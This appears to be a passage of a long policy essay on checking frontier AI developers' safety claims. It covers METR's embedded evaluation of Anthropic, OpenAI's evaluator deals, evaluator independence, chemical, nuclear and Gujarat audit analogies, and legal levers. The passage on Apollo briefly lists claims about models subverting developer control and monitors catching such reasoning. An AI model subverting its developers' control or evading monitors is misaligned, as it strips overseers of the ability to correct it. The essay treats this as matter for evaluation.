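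The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high. But it omitted Anthropic's most important doubt, that it might already have crossed the threshold, and a reader would have assumed the threshold was still some way off. Critics with only the public report could not have discovered this. METR's finding is so far the clearest example of an embedded evaluator exposing a gap between Anthropic's public account and its private one.

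### The missing evidence

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

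Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how it accelerated its research would help rivals do the same and speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so readers can't tell which concern decided any particular one.

METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. The missing evidence therefore matters more than it would if it pointed clearly in one direction, because other experts might have read it differently. AP (2026) reported the doubling on the day METR published it, so the conclusion reached a wide audience that could not examine the main evidence for it.

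Anthropic's redaction right in this case was also broader than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. According to METR, the company could remove "any non-public information" from the assessment, whereas the October announcement referred to narrow categories. METR began the work in August, so it may have been operating under an older agreement. Even so, Anthropic held this broader right over the first major publication after it had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control. It is too early to say whether the narrower right will let METR publish more. That depends largely on whether the agreed categories include information that could help competitors.

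Companies have some reason to be cautious about letting sensitive information leave their own systems. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed that neither incident exposed sensitive information. The incidents are a better argument for having evaluators work on a company's own computers, as they do at Anthropic, than for showing them less.

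### OpenAI's pledge and its terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms don't meet Altman's pledge.

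| | What Altman pledged to match | Anthropic's terms, October | OpenAI's terms, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Permanent, by Amodei's promise | Four months for Apollo, and a first phase for METR |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Some of what OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Subject | Safety practices, commitments, incidents and training | Risks, incidents and practices | Agreed questions, with METR's alignment assessment covering one training run |
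| Conversations with staff | No specific rule | Employees encouraged to share as with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns from them only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | No editorial control | Narrow categories, and no veto | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says assessors' access depends on what each evaluation needs, and can include unfinished models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. It describes the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises from late September, and doesn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim about the Accord is plausibly accurate, but takes the omission as a sign that the company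 is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and that others criticised the restrictions on access.

Under the rule about conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds its own proof. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it is least helpful when a company has kept poor records, because evaluators then rely most on what people tell them. Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

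Narrow terms can also have advantages. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the deal, recommends building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators can confirm or disprove. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not lead models to attempt it.
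- Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

A clear answer to any of these would be more useful than a vague report after months of general access. But the four claims are about the models, and Amodei's proposal uses embedded evaluators mainly to check on the company. An evaluator limited to agreed questions can easily miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

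METR has more freedom, but only within a single project. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, test models at different stages of training and search the run's records. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might one day own it.

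OpenAI may have gone further than Anthropic in the amount of work its outside evaluators do. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time for four months, they will put in two person-years, whereas METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year. However, Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to stay, and six METR staff now have access.

This is one of the better examples of a rival following Anthropic. Altman made his pledge immediately, in direct response to Amodei's, and within about two months OpenAI had begun admitting outsiders to parts of the company that few people see. It has so far matched only part of Anthropic's promise in practice. But OpenAI had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident over the summer. According to IT之家, METR's investigators read thousands of logs on a laptop that OpenAI supplied. The incident and the pressure from Washington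 might have led to something similar without Anthropic's promise.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Support for embedding evaluators spread faster than the practice. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), credits frontier companies with calling for embedded evaluators. It links to posts by five executives, none of them from Meta: Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk (whose AI business is now part of SpaceX), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

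It is unclear whether Google, Meta or SpaceX has since given any evaluator employee-like access. All three have joined the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but occasional visits from an auditor would satisfy that wording. Google and Meta took part in METR's joint exercise in the spring. METR's website doesn't list SpaceX or xAI among its past partners, so SpaceX, which has the weakest framework of the five developers, may also have had the least contact with METR, the best-known evaluator.

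### How independent the evaluators are

Because of the redactions, the public often has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement only if METR's judgement is independent. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, which more than 100 people signed, says that an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. It also says that evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and that companies should let in several evaluators so that the public can see where they disagree.

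METR meets the conditions on ownership and payment. The rule about other business is harder to meet for a consulting firm such as Accenture or a company such as Goodfire. Gyges, who also doubts METR's independence, likens its role at Anthropic to a "fig leaf".

Because of METR's social ties to AI companies, Gyges suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results, which would be a sensible way to find out how serious they are. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, but readers need more than disclosure to judge how sceptical to be.

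Some evidence, however, suggests that METR does not protect its friends from criticism. Its staff list now includes Greenblatt, who criticised Anthropic's 2025 security footnote. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold that the company had said they had not reached, which METR could easily have left out.

A more specific problem is that METR wants to remain welcome at the companies it evaluates. In its spring report on four companies, METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected its decisions. It offered participants a "silent exit" from the exercise, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. Even a well-intentioned evaluator with no friends at the company therefore has a reason to be gentle, because it needs the company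 to let it in again.

Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, not all of whom could work on Anthropic. METR may soon hire more, since it reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

A small team can still catch practices that show up in many records. Suppose evaluators can examine only 5% of a company's records, chosen at random. If staff skip a safety check once, the evaluators have a 5% chance of seeing the record of it. If staff skip it twenty times, the evaluators have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of those records. So even six people could make it risky for staff to routinely neglect a safeguard, provided that the evaluators choose the sample and staff keep honest records. They would probably miss a single bad decision that few people knew about.

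METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's supply could be worth millions of dollars. METR couldn't test models without tokens, but it also relies on free ones for its everyday engineering, so it has something to lose if it falls out with the companies.

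Gyges also traces indirect links through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR but admits having no proof.

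These links show that METR's funding rules cover AI companies and their employees but not investors. A foundation whose backers own part of Anthropic has an interest in the company's success, even if it also wants strict oversight. The links don't show that anyone influenced a METR report, and METR now has enough donors that it could probably survive losing any one of them.

The hardest problem for METR to solve is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges complains that Anthropic granted little beyond the right to publish, when it could have given a real auditor enforceable oversight powers. Amodei promised permanent access, but seven months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

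Expelling METR straight after a harsh report would look terrible, which gives the evaluators some protection. But Anthropic could restrict them less conspicuously by answering questions more slowly, giving them fewer systems to inspect or letting an agreement lapse during a quiet period. METR's right to comment on redactions would not by itself reveal such changes. Evaluators would also need to report regularly on what access they had requested and received, much as the open letter's call for transparency about access implies. Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers, and such a law could also stop Anthropic from removing its own.

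## Voluntary safety programmes in other industries

Frontier developers' voluntary standards are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, but economists have studied similar programmes in older industries. American chemical companies adopted a common programme in the late 1980s and added independent certification about fifteen years later, so researchers could study it with and without outside checks. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, backed by a powerful regulator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the rules for choosing and paying factories' pollution auditors, then measured the effect on the auditors' reports and on pollution.

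### Responsible Care without outside checks

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole chemical industry, because most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet its duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

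King and Lenox could test the programme because American plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have hidden poor performance by making good and bad companies look alike. They also suggest that critics may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions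 by nearly half over the decade. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the study.

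Companies also chose whether to join, and the programme may have attracted firms whose pollution was unusually hard to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this problem by looking at each firm's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, for example, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing that plant with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

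Their final estimate, from 2013, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process in one plant doesn't spread to the firm's other plants, which is debatable. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found increases of only 7 to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

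The programme may have done more for safety at work. In a separate study, the same two economists estimated that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. An explosion injures a company's own staff and destroys its equipment, whereas neighbours breathe much of its pollution. A voluntary code may therefore work better when it helps companies do something they already have reason to do. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no such benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other chemical companies had caught up by then.

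### What certification added

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other chemical companies looked at how a member managed its safety and environmental work. Li and colleagues describe a test two years later, in which a campaign group asked plants for information that Responsible Care obliged them to share. Only a quarter were willing and able to provide it.

In 2002, the association approved a stricter system. From 2005, members had to have independent auditors examine their headquarters and plants, and had to renew their certificates every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outside critics with good data helped change an industry's rules.

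The new rules had little measurable effect on the plants' emissions or accidents. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory. The final version (2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

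A likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems. As Vidovic and colleagues explain, a company had to show that it had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and that it was making progress. It did not have to reduce its pollution to any particular level, so a plant could pollute heavily and still pass.

Certifying management systems may still be useful in some cases. Some studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certificate, found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, and those that do may already be keener to improve.

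AI safety frameworks have much in common with Responsible Care. Each company largely sets its own goals, and Anthropic's policy provides for an outside audit of whether the company followed its procedures. Such an audit could confirm that Anthropic ran its tests and held the required meetings, but the tests might still miss a dangerous model. The harms that matter most also resemble pollution more than workplace accidents, because they would fall mainly on people outside the company.

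Journalists can follow five frontier AI developers much more easily than 1,500 companies, so a careless developer is less able to hide behind an industry-wide programme. But outsiders have no figure for AI comparable to a plant's annual toxic releases. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If safety frameworks were having as little effect as Responsible Care, nobody outside the companies could currently show it with the same confidence.

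### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team visits each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice.

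The team presents its findings to the company's senior management, and INPO grades the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who understand the grade.

Those colleagues have good reason to care, because federal law makes all the other reactor operators contribute to the bill if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. A serious accident could also turn the public against every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money even without an accident.

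The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs all this with its power to close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to share its assessments with the NRC because its members know that it can.

Safety at American reactors improved. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but its contribution is hard to isolate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more when their reactors keep running.

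INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

Of these programmes, INPO covers the industry most like frontier AI in size and in the kind of harm it could cause. Meltdowns are too rare for its members to learn much from counting them, but they can count emergency shutdowns and other early signs of trouble. AI developers could also count unauthorised actions by their models, or hours in which a monitor was not working, but they would first have to agree on what counts as each.

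AI companies would find INPO's inspections harder to copy. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they worked. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn secrets worth a lot of money. Inspectors from outside the industry would avoid this problem, but they might know less about the work and would put less personal pressure on chief executives. Nuclear engineers also had a much better idea of what a well-run reactor looked like than anyone now has of adequate safeguards for a model that can do AI research.

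INPO's limited success also only weakly supports the race to the top as Amodei describes it. Companies raised one another's standards, but customers and recruits played almost no part because they never saw the grades. The pressure came from peers who would share the cost of a disaster, and from an insurer and a regulator. Frontier AI developers have no common insurance pool, and the United States has no AI regulator with power comparable to the NRC's authority to shut down a plant.

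### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Independent auditors can also be ineffective because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with Gujarat's pollution regulator, that tested how much this conflict of interest matters.

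Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Researchers studied 473 of these plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to new rules.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
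| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Auditors usually charged much less than the cost of a proper audit, which the researchers estimated at around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported. To check, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the usual rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

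The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a cut of 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate audits gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to cut pollution, because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the power when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a plant was only slightly over.

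The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Higher pay alone, for example, would do little if nobody checked the work. They also caution that two years is a short time and that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt the approach. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015 (3ie, 2019).

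The experiment is a reason not to let AI companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it chose METR and can end the arrangement. A central fund, paid for by all frontier developers, could hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Purely random assignment would be awkward with so few companies and qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments would suit AI better.

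Rechecks are harder to transfer because they need a right answer to compare with. A second team could repeat an evaluator's jailbreak tests or search the same records for incidents, but it would have no right answer for checking a judgement that the risk of a catastrophe is "low". Two evaluators who agreed might share the same mistaken assumptions. If pay depended on accuracy, evaluators would also have a reason to concentrate on questions that can be checked, which may not be the most important ones.

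In terms of the earlier model of detection and loss, a higher chance of exposure made the plants clean up only where exposure would also have brought a large loss. This is a further warning about relying on outside checks, because Gujarat's regulator could impose that loss itself, whereas evaluators of frontier developers can only publish what they find.

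## What would hold Anthropic to its practices if critics stopped checking

A few people do much of the detailed checking of Anthropic. Greenblatt objected to the weaker security footnote of May 2025 nine days after it appeared, Habryka worked out where the company ran its models, and six METR staff have access to its offices and internal tools. Any of them could change jobs, lose access or tire of the work. Anthropic's practices would then depend more on its governance, staff and investors, and on the law.

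### How scrutiny could weaken

Many of the people who could judge Anthropic's safety work already work there. *Have we already lost*, an April 2026 essay by a contributor to METR's original proposal for scaling policies, argues that Anthropic now employs more than half of the AI safety field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the field "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". One commenter called this an exaggeration, since many safety organisations have nothing to do with the company. Another thought it plausible for technical work but false for governance and public opinion. Even if it is true only of technical work, that is worrying, because judging the argument in a Risk Report requires technical researchers.

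Pay draws more evaluators to Anthropic. Karpf says he keeps seeing the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Evaluators who hope to work at Anthropic have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

Donations could have a similar effect on whole organisations. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The share counts in the article imply that together they own roughly 10% of the company, so the pledges cover about 8%, or around $80 billion for every trillion dollars that Anthropic is worth. Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety groups, but a group that hopes for a grant may soften its criticism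 years before any money arrives. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but a smaller organisation might find that harder.

People move in both directions between AI companies and their critics. In October 2025, Kevin Klyman, who helped produce an index of AI companies' transparency, took a job at Google, one of the companies it scores. His colleagues had finalised the scores by then, and one of them reviewed his contributions. Zarkesh, Coxon and Adler moved the other way, becoming public critics after working at a frontier developer, and they knew things no outsider could have known.

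Contracts can keep former employees quiet. In July 2024, Habryka revealed that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company and not to disclose that they had signed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but Neel Nanda, a former employee, answered that his had explicitly forbidden it. Anthropic changed course publicly only after an outsider had found out, two months after a similar scandal at OpenAI. Evaluators have faced similar limits. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was confidential, that it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody should call the work an audit.

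Loyalty is harder to document, because loyal people mostly stay silent. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the best of the frontier developers may fear that criticizing it will help a worse one. This fear is reasonable, but if enough people act on it, Anthropic will get less scrutiny than other developers from the people who understand it best, even though it asks for the most trust.

Checking is also tiring. Zach Stein-Perlman alone ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored seven companies on their safety practices. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, giving no reason in his notice, and said he might return or hand it to someone else. Meanwhile, critics have more to read. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, and its share prospectus has 69,800 words on risks to investors (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on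 AI’s risks to investors*), which would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed.

Public criticism of Anthropic continued in late 2026, when more than 1,000 people signed a statement against the company. But comparing two versions of a security standard is much harder than signing a statement, and only a few people do it.

### What happened to transparency between 2023 and 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data or how people use its models. The index is the longest record of how much AI companies disclose. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

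| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Some of the fall in scores comes from changes in method. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and that it added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4.

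Anthropic did better than most companies. It disclosed all but two of the things OpenAI did, and more besides. But in 2025 it didn't submit the transparency report the researchers had asked for, so they had to collect the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher.

The index also offers evidence on whether companies are rewarded for openness. Five leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. If they are right, outside scoring can discourage very low scores without starting a race to the top.

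### Who could notice a lapse, and who could punish it

Anyone who replaced the critics would have to find out that Anthropic had dropped a practice and make the company regret it. Few of the candidates for that role can easily do both.

| | Could they find a hidden lapse? | What could they do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if staff or reviewers tell it | Replace most of the board |
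| Staff | Yes, often before anyone else | Object, resign or go public |
| Customers | Only if it affects the product | Buy from someone else |
| Shareholders | Rarely before it becomes public | Sell or sue, but not outvote the founders |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, by demanding documents and testimony | Seek orders, then fines for breaking them |
| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Sue for fines and court orders |

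Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, describes the Trust's trustees as financially disinterested and gives them the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. This partly answers the worry Stein-Perlman raised in the title of a 2024 post, that the Trust might be powerless. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

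The trustees also depend on others for information. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. When Anthropic filed for its IPO, the four sitting trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their right to request an outside review of any Risk Report partly makes up for this. But replacing directors is too drastic a response to a skipped test. And in February 2026 the whole board, including directors the Trust had chosen, voted to withdraw the pause commitment.

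Staff are the most likely to notice a lapse. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has let them report suspected breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report concerns that executive. When Anthropic announced this version, it admitted to several small lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late. So the company sometimes finds and discloses its faults without outside pressure. An anonymous report of a serious lapse would be a much harder test of the system, because the people who receive it may have approved the decision. Employees who go public could also lose friends and, since most of them own shares, money.

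The law protects only some employees who speak up. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who learned that a monitor had been off for a month might not be covered. More general laws protect people who report crimes and other legal violations, but dropping a voluntary practice often breaks no law.

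Business customers may have more influence than individual ones. The three most transparent companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask hard questions before signing a contract. This is only a correlation, and business customers care most about their own data and the product's reliability. Still, a large customer could make an independent security audit a condition of buying Claude, and could enforce that condition without critics' help.

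### Shareholders and securities law

Anthropic's new shareholders can't make it behave better by voting. The founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". This arrangement also protects the company from investors who want it to spend less on safety.

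However, American law lets investors who buy newly issued shares sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to show that the company was at least reckless. A company that exaggerates its safeguards therefore takes a bigger risk once it has sold shares to the public.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission can punish companies for false safety claims under securities law, but it acted against the Brazilian mining company Vale only after a disaster. One of Vale's dams collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. In 2022, the commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and Vale later paid $55.9 million to settle.

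Investors who sue can usually recover only money they have lost. If Anthropic secretly cut a month of testing and its profits rose, they would have little to sue for. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements, such as a company's claim that it takes safety seriously, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make more of them. Chakravorti adds that the prospectus covers the risks to investors at length but says little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests a second document for the public.

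Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware, where it is incorporated, lets shareholders of a listed company sue over that duty if together they hold at least $2 million of its shares. A determined group of critics could afford this. But courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and people who own no shares cannot sue over this duty.

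### The Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general

Government investigators can compel companies to hand over information that METR can only request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry at the end of September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, after news of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

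*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent each company 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from its executives. Marketing matters because the agency can act against deceptive business practices. If it compares what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers wrote to one another, it will be checking the company's claims as critics do, but with far better access.

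The FTC has so far announced an inquiry but no findings. If it finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it. Such an order can require outside assessments for many years. Facebook accepted one in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. The outside assessors did not stop Facebook from violating the order, and it paid $5 billion in 2019 for doing so.

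The FTC may also have reasons other than safety. Anthropic warned investors that it expected to keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the agency's focus on the company appears to support this. People at other AI companies also received demands for testimony, so the evidence of unfair treatment is mixed. But if an agency would pursue Anthropic however the company behaved, the threat would give Anthropic no extra reason to keep its safeguards. Critics who make false accusations lose influence over the company for the same reason.

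California has gone further, against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law. He sued in mid-November. California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case is only weeks old, but if the state wins on the charge of misleading the public, every developer will have a stronger reason to make its safety claims match its conduct. However, the incident behind the suit was one of the industry's most public failures. A less public lapse would be much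 less likely to attract a prosecutor, unless someone reported it.

### Duties to publish and duties to be audited

Most of the new rules make companies disclose things. Far fewer make them let someone check what they disclose.

| Rule | What companies must disclose | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, since January 2026 | A safety framework and reports on new models, with serious incidents reported to the state within 15 days | Nobody outside the company |
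| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | A safety framework, with serious incidents reported to the state within 72 hours | Nobody outside the company |
| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
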